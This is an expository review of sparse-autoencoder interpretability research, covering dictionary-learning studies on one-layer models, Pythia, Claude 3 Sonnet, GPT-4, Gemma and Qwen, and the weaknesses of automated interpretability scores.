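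"Towards Monosemanticity" examines one dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely. In a sample of 100 million tokens, 168 of these latents never fired and another 292 fired on less than one token in a million. The analysis excludes both groups, leaving 3,636 latents.

A one-layer model makes a latent's effects easy to work out. After the MLP there is only a layer normalisation and a matrix $W_U$, which turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model thinks it is to come next. Apart from the rescaling in the layer normalisation, a latent with direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i$ adds

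$$f_i \, W_U W_{out}\, d_i$$

to those scores. One can therefore list the tokens that a latent promotes without running the model at all.

This simplicity also limits the experiment. If the rest of the model uses a layer's activations almost linearly, that layer is a likely place to find features that are directions. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their results may be less likely to carry over to deeper models.

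### A latent for Arabic script

The latent they examined in most detail responds to the script that Arabic, Farsi and Urdu share. To check it, they needed an automatic test of whether a token belongs to text in that script. They used the score

$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

where $s$ is a string that ends at the token. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic letters in blocks of their own. Bricken and colleagues could therefore set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character in the string came from those blocks and to 10⁻¹⁰ if any did not. About 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, so an all-Arabic string scores roughly ln(1/0.0013), or 6.6, and a string with a single Latin letter scores about −16.

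By this test, Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, about 600 times its share of the text as a whole. The percentage is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when the activation is above 5.

*Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, lists three possible reasons for the weak activations on other text. The test may be wrong, since it counts a line break in the middle of an Arabic passage as non-Arabic. The model may distinguish Arabic from other text poorly, because it is weak and often receives an Arabic character only as two fragments. Or the SAE may have too few latents, in which case features without their own latent would weakly activate many others. Only the third would be a fault in the decomposition, and the experiment does not show which of the three apply.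 The weak activations probably have little effect on the output, however, because a latent's effect grows with its activation, and most of this latent's total activation is on Arabic text.

The latent also misses some Arabic. In the examples Bricken and colleagues examined, it did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", but a different Arabic latent did. When a character spans two tokens, the latent usually fires only on the second. Its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the script test over 40 million tokens. "Arabic script" is therefore a good description of what activates the latent, but covering Arabic takes several of the dictionary's latents.

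To see what the latent does, Bricken and colleagues removed it. They ran a passage through the model as far as the MLP, replaced each activation vector $x$ with $x - f_i(x)\,d_i$, and ran the rest of the model. They subtracted from the real activation instead of substituting the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE's other errors could not affect the result. The model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The only predictions that improved were for punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts.

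They also did the reverse, which they call pinning. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, a prompt with an obvious continuation, and held the latent at its highest observed value. The model continued in Arabic script.

These effects are better evidence than the activations alone, because an SAE could find a pattern in the text that is present in the neurons' activations but that the model doesn't use. The SAE's training objective depends only on the 512 activations, so training did not push the latent towards sensible effects on the output.

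### The latent is not a neuron

Someone reading the neurons one at a time would almost certainly have missed Arabic. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 strongest examples of every neuron and found only one in Arabic. Of the other 19 examples for the same neuron, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic.

The latent's direction has length 1, and 27 of the 512 neurons have weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude. If the direction were spread evenly over all the neurons, each weight would have a magnitude of 1/√512, or about 0.04. The three weights largest in magnitude are negative. A ReLU neuron cannot have a negative activation, so a negative weight means the latent lowers an activation that would be positive in the rest of the reconstruction.

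Many neurons are involved, but some of their contributions might cancel and leave a single neuron that tracks Arabic well, so Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron whose activation correlated best with the latent's. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small fraction of the text that activates it. Superposition would explain the mixture, since a passage rarely contains two languages, so languages can share a neuron with little interference.

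Most latents may be spread this widely. Neel Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a different one-layer model, which has 2,048 neurons. He left out the latents that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, about 60% of the total. In about 92% of the rest, the ten largest weights together contributed less than 35% of the direction's squared length. About 4% were mostly a single neuron, and another 4% were mostly a handful of neurons. Of the first eight latents he inspected, six seemed interpretable, including some of the widely spread ones.

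Nanda could not rule out that the SAE adds noise and that the model's own features involve fewer neurons. Part of the spread across neurons also has no effect on the model, so a neuron can have a sizeable weight in a latent without mattering to what the latent does. $W_{out}$ compresses his 2,048 neurons to 512 numbers, which discards three quarters of the dimensions. The SAE still has to reconstruct those dimensions, and a significant part of each latent's direction lies in them. The same fraction is lost in the model of Bricken and colleagues, where 512 neurons write to 128 numbers.

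### Three more hand-picked latents

Bricken and colleagues ran similar checks on three other latents, which respond to DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). For each latent, they also looked for a match in an SAE trained on the second copy of the model.

| Latent | Correlation with automatic test | Correlation with best match in second model | What the most similar neuron responds to |
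|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | a mixture of non-English languages |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | mostly other text, with a tiny share of DNA |
| base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | base64, but also code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 | the same mixture of languages as for Arabic |

The correlations with the automatic tests depend on the tests as well as the latents. The base64 test is too broad because it also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. (This latent is also one of three for base64 in the dictionary of 4,096.) The DNA test is too strict and rejects "TGG AGT" because of the space. Bricken and colleagues read a sample of the cases where the DNA latent and the test disagreed, and found that the latent was right in all but two.

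They chose these four latents because the contexts are easy to define, and they describe the choice as cherry-picking. A similar test would be hard to write for a latent that responds to text about fantasy games, for example. The four cases show that an SAE can find specific, causally effective directions that no single neuron matches, but they don't show how common such directions are.

### Rating typical latents

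Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the paper, then rated a more representative sample of latents and neurons without being told which were which. For each one, he saw the tokens it promotes and text from 11 equal intervals spanning its whole range of activation. The whole range matters because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one reads only their strongest examples.

Jermyn formed a hypothesis about each unit and scored intervals of its activation out of 14. The score covered his confidence in the hypothesis, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the tokens that activated the unit and the tokens the unit promoted. He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

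The gap is wide enough that the small sample is not much of a problem. The only rater, Jermyn, was also an author, which is a more serious weakness. A neuron is active on far more tokens than a latent, so someone who had worked with both could probably guess fairly often which one he was rating. A second rater's scores might have shown how much the result depended on Jermyn's judgement.

The ratings were also lower for weak activations. Many latents fitted their descriptions across the whole range, but Bricken reports that some fitted only in the top 60% and quickly became harder to interpret below that. Since most activations are weak, many of these latents' activations fall in the range where their descriptions are least reliable.

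One possible cause is that the latent's encoder pattern is slightly misaligned with the feature it should detect. Suppose the pattern has a dot product of 1 with that feature's direction and 0.2 with the direction of an unrelated feature. At strength 5, the intended feature adds 5 to the latent's score and the unrelated one adds 1. If the latent's threshold is below 1, it will fire strongly on text with the intended feature, but also weakly on text with only the unrelated one.

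### Automated descriptions

Rating by hand is slow, so Bricken and colleagues also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, describe the latents and neurons. Claude wrote a short description of each unit from up to 49 examples of its activity. In a separate run, it used only that description to predict the unit's activity, on a scale from 0 to 9, for every token in 60 new examples. Twenty of these contained the tokens that most strongly activate the unit, but in the wrong context. For a latent that responds to "the" in writing about machine learning, these examples would include "the" in other kinds of text, so a description that mentioned only the word would lead to poor predictions.

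Claude's predictions correlated significantly better with the true activations for latents than for neurons. But the test examples contained far more activity than ordinary text. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the examples to match how often each unit fires in ordinary text, many of the latents' scores fell almost to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. The scores of rare latents are very sensitive to false positives. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000 and its description wrongly picks out one in 1,000, there are ten false positives for every real activation. The descriptions may therefore capture what a latent responds to but be too broad to predict when it fires in ordinary text.

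In a second test, of the unit's effect on the output, Claude received the unit's description and 100 vocabulary tokens, 50 that the unit strongly promotes and 50 random ones. It judged whether each token would plausibly come next after the unit fired. Its average accuracy was 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The median for neurons was only 53%. This test is the more persuasive of the two because the SAE was trained without the output weights.

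### How much of the layer the latents cover

Readable latents could still account for only a small part of what the layer does. One check on this is the loss recovered, which is 79% for the dictionary of 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied and 94.5% for one with 131,072.

Nanda measured how much using a zeroed MLP as the baseline, which is easy to beat, inflates such percentages in his own model. His SAE recovered 92% of the loss by this measure, but replacing every neuron's activation with its average, which removes all information about the text, recovered 25%. With average activations as the baseline instead, his SAE recovered about 89%.

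More seriously, loss recovered includes the contribution of every latent, even those nobody can interpret. A stricter test would replace each latent's activation with the value predicted from its description, then measure the loss. Bricken and colleagues considered this but found the simplest version too expensive. They estimated that for 100,000 latents, a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices. The descriptions of those 4,096 latents therefore explain at most 79% of the layer's contribution, and possibly much less.

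### Structure in the model or in the text

To test whether the latents were accidents of one training run, Bricken and colleagues looked for similar ones in a second model. They matched each latent in the first model with the latent in the second whose activations were most similar over the same text. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way. The comparison favours the latents a little, because each latent had about 4,000 possible matches and each neuron had only 512.

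Matched latents agreed less well on which tokens they promote. For the Arabic pair, the correlation between their output scores was only 0.23, although both gave high scores to Arabic tokens. Most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to Arabic, and the scores of those tokens were close to noise. A more extreme pair fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE*, and predicts the full stop that follows it in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their output scores were negatively correlated, because the full stop was the only token relevant to either latent. When Bricken and colleagues multiplied each activation by the score of the token that came next, matched latents agreed much more closely.

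Both models learned from the same text, however, so the latents could match because they describe the text rather than the models. As a control, which later studies extended, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the trained model and trained an SAE on the result. Shuffling keeps the same weight values but destroys what the model learned.

Many latents of the shuffled model fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text, such as code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find convincing descriptions for them. But when Claude predicted activations from descriptions, the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the trained model's. Single-token latents are easy to describe, and the transformer needs no training to produce them, because even random weights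 give each token its own pattern of activity.

Once Bricken and colleagues excluded the single-token latents, the trained model's latents scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons. Jermyn also rated the trained model's latents higher, partly because the ratings included sensible effects on the output, which a shuffled model cannot have. For the same reason, Claude's judgements about promoted tokens were no better than chance for the shuffled model.

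A good score for predicting a latent's activations is therefore weak evidence that the latent reflects something the model has learned. Stronger evidence for the trained model's latents comes from the ones that respond to a context and not just to a word, and from the match between what activates a latent and what it makes the model predict.

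## The residual stream of larger models

Bricken and colleagues decomposed the neurons of a one-layer model. Most later work trains SAEs on the residual stream of deeper models, which changes the baseline for comparison. The obvious way to read the stream without an SAE is one coordinate at a time, which should work badly because the stream's axes are largely arbitrary.

### Two small Pythia models

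In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with residual streams of 512 and 1,024 coordinates. Their SAEs used the L1 penalty and one shared matrix for encoder and decoder, so a latent's encoder pattern was also its direction. For each layer of Pythia-70M, they scored 150 latents by automated interpretability, much as Bricken and colleagues did with Claude. But here GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and GPT-3.5 predicted the activity. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activity.

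They scored four other sets of directions in the same way:

- the raw coordinates of the stream;
- random directions;
- the directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which are at right angles and capture as much of the variance as possible;
- the directions from independent component analysis (ICA), along which the activations look as unlike a bell curve as possible.

In the early layers, the SAE latents scored far higher than all four alternatives, but the lead shrank with depth. By layer 4, the fifth of six, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the latents had almost no advantage. ICA was the best of the alternatives despite learning from only about 4 million activation vectors, while the SAEs had up to 50 million, so the early lead may be slightly overstated. Having more directions doesn't explain the lead, because dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream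 has dimensions scored about as well as large ones.

The scores were modest. The first five in one layer 1 dictionary, where the order of latents is arbitrary, were 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the second latent as "actions performed by a subject or object", which predicted its activity worse than chance.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that latents in late layers may be more complex, or easier to understand from their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see. One latent in the last layer supports the second idea. The tokens it promotes most are all forms of a closing parenthesis, but the text before one would be a mixture of dates, acronyms and ordinary phrases.

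The raw coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, as expected from the rotation argument. In an earlier post from the same project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, the layer 2 coordinates had scored as high as the latents and well above random directions, mostly because of the scoring method. Half the test passages were chosen because they strongly activated the unit and half were chosen at random, and some coordinates stay high through a whole passage, such as one full of numbers. If a coordinate takes the values 8, 10, 8 and 10 in such a passage and 0, 2, 0 and 2 in another, predicting 9 throughout the first and 1 throughout the second gives a correlation of 0.97 without explaining any of the variation within either. When the two kinds of passage were scored separately, the latents beat every alternative on both.

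The later paper's main scores still mix the two kinds of passage, but the latents also score highest on random passages alone. The coordinates outscored random directions in the post but not in the paper, and the reason is less clear. The paper sets negative activations to zero for both, which may partly explain the change.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared latents with PCA by editing Pythia-410M. They used sentences in which Alice gives Bob a snack and the model has to supply the name "Bob". They ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" instead, recorded the latents' activations, and then ran it on the original while setting a few latents at a time to the recorded values. They needed fewer edits with latents than with principal components to bring the output equally close to that of the "Vanessa" version. But even editing every latent can't make the outputs match exactly, because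 the SAE misses part of the activation, whereas a full set of principal components captures all of it.

What the SAE missed was substantial. Replacing the stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss. A value of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.)

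SAEs worked less well on the MLPs' hidden units than on the residual stream. They still found many latents that were more interpretable than neurons, but so many others died that a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons might have fewer than half its latents active enough to score.

### Cross-layer superposition

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a far larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024 without publishing its size. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model because they expected to find abstract features there and wanted to reduce the effect of cross-layer superposition.

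Every layer adds to the same stream, so the output often depends little on which of several neighbouring layers writes a feature, or whether each writes part of it. Suppose a feature has strength 6 because the MLPs of layers 10, 11 and 12 contribute 1, 2 and 3. An SAE on one of those MLPs would receive only part of the feature, perhaps too weak a part to justify a latent. An SAE on the stream after layer 12 would receive all 6. After layer 11 it would receive only 3, so the residual stream doesn't help with features that later layers complete.

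Templeton and colleagues believe, but have not measured, that many features in large models have this form. If they are right, a layer's neurons can be hard to interpret because the layer contains only part of a feature, and no dictionary for that layer alone could fix this.

### Latents against neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

A latent in the residual stream might still correspond to a single neuron. Each neuron in an earlier layer writes its own fixed vector to the stream, so an SAE could just learn those vectors, in which case reading the neurons directly would be just as useful.

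Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of latents from their dictionary of 1 million and correlated each one's activity with that of every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, the most closely correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also looked at what the best-matching neurons responded to and saw almost no resemblance to the latents. No residual-stream coordinate correlated strongly with a latent either.

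Low correlations rule out a dedicated neuron, but they are weaker evidence of how many neurons are involved. If a latent's activity were the sum of 12 independent neurons that varied equally, its correlation with each would be 1/√12, or 0.29, which is below the threshold. Rarity also lowers the correlation. Suppose a latent is on for one token in a million, and a neuron is always on with it but also on for 1% of all text. If we treat both as either on or off, their correlation is only about 0.01. So the result is consistent with features that many neurons carry jointly, but also with features that involve only a dozen neurons, or a few neurons that also respond to many other things.

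Templeton and colleagues also tested whether the neurons were interpretable in their own right, since they could have been even if they represented different things from the latents. They read a random sample of 50 neurons and 50 latents and found the neurons much harder to interpret, because they typically responded to several unrelated contexts. They then had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predict their activity from the descriptions. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents on average. Opus also graded how closely the activating text matched the description, and random latents scored higher than neurons of the preceding layer.

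Both sets of scores compare latents on the residual stream with neurons in MLPs. This comparison is relevant to anyone interpreting neurons, but it changes both the method and the place in the model. Some of the gap could come from the stream itself, which accumulates the outputs of all earlier layers. Templeton and colleagues did not score the stream's raw coordinates. Evidence about those comes from the Pythia models and from OpenAI's work on GPT-2 Small and GPT-4.

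### The Golden Gate Bridge and errors in code

One latent in the dictionary of 34 million responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, and some weaker ones are on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Unicode provides an automatic test for Arabic, but a topic like this has no such test, so Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0, for irrelevant text, to 3, for a clean match. The strong activations fitted the description well, and the grades fell as the activations weakened.

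Measuring how often the latent fails to activate on text about the bridge is harder, since it requires an unbiased sample of such text. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues tested the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. In every one, this latent had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. It also activates on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

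Templeton and colleagues then steered the model with this latent. They held it at ten times its highest observed value while the model answered ordinary questions, on which the latent is not normally active, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had based their description of the latent only on the text that activates it, and the description also correctly predicted its effect on the output. But ten times the maximum is far outside the range that occurs in ordinary use, so the experiment is better evidence of the effects the direction can have than of its usual effect.

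Templeton and colleagues narrowed down the description of a second latent, from the dictionary of 1 million, by looking at where it fired. It fired on a Python function in which someone had misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. Nor was it a general latent for typos, because it did not fire when "rihgt" appeared in English directions for walking across town. It also fired on code with no typo, such as a division by zero or a string added to an integer. The description "errors in code" fits these cases, although Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other latents represent particular kinds of error.

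Steering worked in both directions. With correct code in the prompt and the latent at three times its maximum, the model made up an error message. With faulty code and the latent at −5 times its maximum, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. When they added a new prompt line at the end, the model rewrote the function correctly, though this last result depended on the exact wording. (A latent's activation is never negative in normal use, so the setting of −5 pushes the stream in a direction that the SAE's own latent never does.)

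A third latent responds to functions that add. It was active on a function called "bar" when "bar" added its two inputs or called another function that did, but not when "bar" multiplied. When Templeton and colleagues held the latent at five times its maximum activation, the model predicted that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3. The function's name and the surrounding text hardly affect this latent, which makes it difficult to explain as a pattern in word frequencies.

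All three are hand-picked, and a simpler method might find such directions too. For a few topics, Templeton and colleagues took the examples they had used to find a latent and subtracted the stream's activity on text without the property from its activity on text with it. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated them most, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as intended. But they had only a handful of examples per direction, and the method might have done much better with hundreds.

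### How many latents it takes to find a concept

Even a dictionary of 34 million latents leaves out much of what Claude 3 Sonnet can talk about. The model can list every London borough and name streets in many of them. To see whether the dictionary had latents for the boroughs, Templeton and colleagues gave the model each name, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Sonnet describe them. A person then judged whether any description was specific to that borough. They found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

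Whether a concept has its own latent depends largely on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues repeated the search for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAE's training data. Frequently mentioned elements nearly always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones usually did not. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts.

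In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. The dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents had roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live ones. A concept therefore needed to appear about once in a million tokens to have an even chance in the smallest dictionary, and about once in 12 million in the largest. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

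They tentatively suggest that Zipf's law explains this. Under that law, the *n*th most common item in a collection is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary's *N* latents represented the *N* most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts would have a frequency proportional to 1/*N*.

If the relation holds for rarer concepts, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, roughly 80 times as many as their largest had. The data would have to grow by the same factor if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, so training would then take over 6,000 times the compute. Templeton and colleagues think that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than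 training the model did.

The relation warrants some caution. The name search had false positives, such as counting the verb "lead" as the metal. The SAE's training text also closely resembled the model's own, so it is unclear whether a concept has to be frequent enough in the SAE's training text or in the model's. And some extra latents divide up old concepts instead of representing new ones. For example, the San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary has eleven finer counterparts in the largest.

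An SAE may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own, through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which two latents could identify together, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State. The same may be true of a borough without its own latent. At least for rare concepts, then, a dictionary can replace a code distributed over neurons with one distributed over latents, instead of separating the features as intended.

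### GPT-2 Small and GPT-4

A few weeks after the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Gao and colleagues published their SAE of 16 million latents for GPT-4. They trained it on the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model, using 40 billion tokens in passages of only 64 tokens, which they acknowledge may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They also trained SAEs on a series of smaller models built like GPT-4. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active latents.

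They also compared latents with residual-stream coordinates, which the Claude study had not scored. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. The best latents predicted the answers better than the best coordinates in both GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. Latents have an advantage in this search because a dictionary has many more latents than the stream has coordinates.

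The other comparison doesn't have this problem. Gao and colleagues deleted one latent at a time from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and recorded the change in the score of every vocabulary token over 16 positions. If $\Delta_j$ is the change in the $j$th of these $N$ scores, they computed

$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\big(\sum_j |\Delta_j|\big)^2}{\sum_j \Delta_j^2}$$

This is the share of the scores that the deletion effectively changes. If a tenth of the scores change by the same amount and the rest don't change, the share is 10%. It was 10% to 14% for deleting a latent and 60% for deleting a coordinate. Changes drawn at random from a bell curve would give about 64%, so deleting a coordinate affects the predictions almost as diffusely as random noise. This is consistent with the Pythia results for coordinates.

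Gao and colleagues also ran a version of the test that Bricken and colleagues had considered too computationally demanding, in which predicted activations replace the real ones. Their version needed less computation because their descriptions were short token patterns with wildcards, which a computer can match without a language model. They replaced each latent's activation in GPT-2 Small with the one its pattern predicted, then ran the rest of the model. The patterns preserved more of the model's performance than word-pair statistics would, although that is a weak baseline. Larger and sparser dictionaries did better.

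They acknowledged that when they sampled a latent's activations at random, the text did not fit a single theme well enough in a large fraction of cases, especially in GPT-4. They hoped that better methods and larger dictionaries would fix this.

### Open dictionaries since 2024

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are closed models, so outsiders could not train SAEs on them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap. The SAEs cover every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The project took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

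Gemma Scope has SAEs at several sites in every layer, so the sites can be compared directly. The SAEs on the residual stream and on the MLP outputs left roughly the same share of variance unexplained, but substituting the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more at the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues think this is because a single MLP supplies only a small part of the stream. If an MLP's output were a tenth of the stream's size, a 20% error in that output would be only a 2% error in what later layers receive, whereas a 20% error in reconstructing the stream itself would reach them in full.

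McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, did the same for the newer Gemma 3, with SAEs on every layer of five models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The largest dictionaries have about 1 million latents and cover the residual stream at four depths in each model. The release also addresses cross-layer superposition more directly with crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct several layers at once. Each latent in these crosscoders reads from one layer and has a separate direction for that layer and for each later one it covers. A single latent could therefore account for the feature in the earlier example, which grows from 1 to 3 to 6 across three layers, whereas separate SAEs would need a latent in each layer. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on only four layers per model, partly because the computing resources required rise steeply with the number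 of layers.

The Google DeepMind team also said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Other groups continued to release dictionaries in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all layers of seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, including two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of each MLP layer for any one token. The larger of the two has 35 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for three Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions.

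These releases cover more models and layers, but not in finer detail. The dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* have between 32,000 and 128,000 latents, while dictionaries trained in 2024 had 16 million for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. If the relation between concept frequency and dictionary size also holds for Qwen, even the largest *Qwen-Scope* dictionary would usually lack a latent for a concept that appears less than once in 130,000 tokens.

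None of the Gemma and Qwen releases include an SAE on the neurons' own activations either. Their SAEs use the residual stream, the attention layers and the MLPs' outputs, where $W_{out}$ has already mixed the neurons. The transcoders in the Gemma releases also don't use the neurons' activations. Direct evidence of how features spread over a layer's neurons still has to come from smaller studies.

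## Whether the features are as interpretable as they look

Gemma Scope has 30 million latents, too many for people to read one at a time, so most claims about how interpretable latents are depend on automated interpretability, in which language models write and test the descriptions. The procedure comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which scored every neuron in GPT-2. According to *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*, only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7. Much of the case for SAEs is that latents score higher than neurons. But a score also depends on which model writes the description and how the description is tested, and every step of the procedure can make a neuron or latent look more interpretable than it is.

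### How a unit can get a score it doesn't deserve

Researchers usually start describing a unit from the texts that activate it most strongly. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on legal contracts, 6 on recipes and 5 on French. Its twenty strongest examples may all be contracts, so the description will be "legal contracts". If the held-out text also comes from the top of the range, the description will predict the neuron's activations well, and the recipes and French will go unnoticed. One remedy is to sample the whole range of activation, as Jermyn did when he rated latents and neurons by hand. Another, described in *Circuit Insights* (2025), is to sort texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations into five clusters and describe each cluster separately.

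A latent's description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Describing it as "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it doesn't fire on most uses of the word, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

A description that is too broad should score worse when a second model uses it to predict activity on held-out text, but this depends on which inactive texts the test includes. Suppose that a latent activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its description mentions only "stop". Suppose also that one passage in 100 contains "stop", and that a tenth of those have "don't" or "won't" before it. A common kind of test uses 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. On average, the description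 would be wrong about less than one of these 100 passages, so its accuracy would be over 99%. In ordinary text, however, nine out of ten passages that matched the description would not activate the latent. The test would reveal this error only if it included harder negatives, such as "stop" in other contexts.

A test set drawn entirely at random is even worse for rare units. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither. Any description that leads the second model to predict that the unit never fires then gets a perfect score, even if it mentions only Socrates.

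The scoring rule can hide errors too. Some tests divide a unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into ten equal bins and check whether a description predicts the right bin. If a unit normally stays below 9 but once reached 100, all its ordinary activations fall into the lowest bin, and a description can score well without distinguishing weak activations from strong ones. Correlation scores favour descriptions that cover all of a unit's activations over ones that exclude everything else. EleutherAI points out that predicting activity on every "stop" can correlate highly with the real activity even if the unit is active on only some of them.

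*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests that take less compute, and many later studies use them. In "detection", a model is given the description and predicts which passages activate the latent. In "fuzzing", it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Both tests measure how well the description predicts when the latent activates. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability* (2025) adds a test of whether the description captures what the latent does to the model's output.

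### Specificity and sensitivity

Describing a latent as "harmful requests" implies that a harmful request is present whenever the latent fires (specificity) and that the latent fires whenever a harmful request is present (sensitivity). A latent that fires on 10 out of 1,000 harmful requests and on nothing else has perfect specificity but a sensitivity of 1%. Its examples would all fit the description, but anyone who used it as a monitor would miss 99% of harmful requests.

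Reading the texts that activate a latent can show only its specificity. Measuring its sensitivity requires texts that contain the concept, chosen without regard to whether the latent fires. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used a language model to generate such texts. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate it and asked for ten new ones with the same property. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. They did not give the model a written description of the latent, because an imprecise description would make a good latent look insensitive.

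They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about 1 million latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between sensitivity and interpretability score was only 0.24.

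To check whether the new passages were just poor imitations, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with real examples and with passages written for other latents. People rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. So the failures were mostly due to the latents, not the passages.

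About 6% of the well-scored latents therefore have a serious gap between what they seem to represent and when they fire. The true figure may be higher, because Tian and colleagues tested only 2,061 of their initial 10,000 latents. They excluded rare latents and those that often stopped firing when their examples were cut to about 20 tokens, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured simple latents. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, both in Gemma Scope and across seven other kinds of SAE. A larger dictionary may have more readable latents that each cover less of their apparent concept. Tian and colleagues did not test neurons, so we don't know whether neurons would do better or worse.

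### Latents from transformers with random weights

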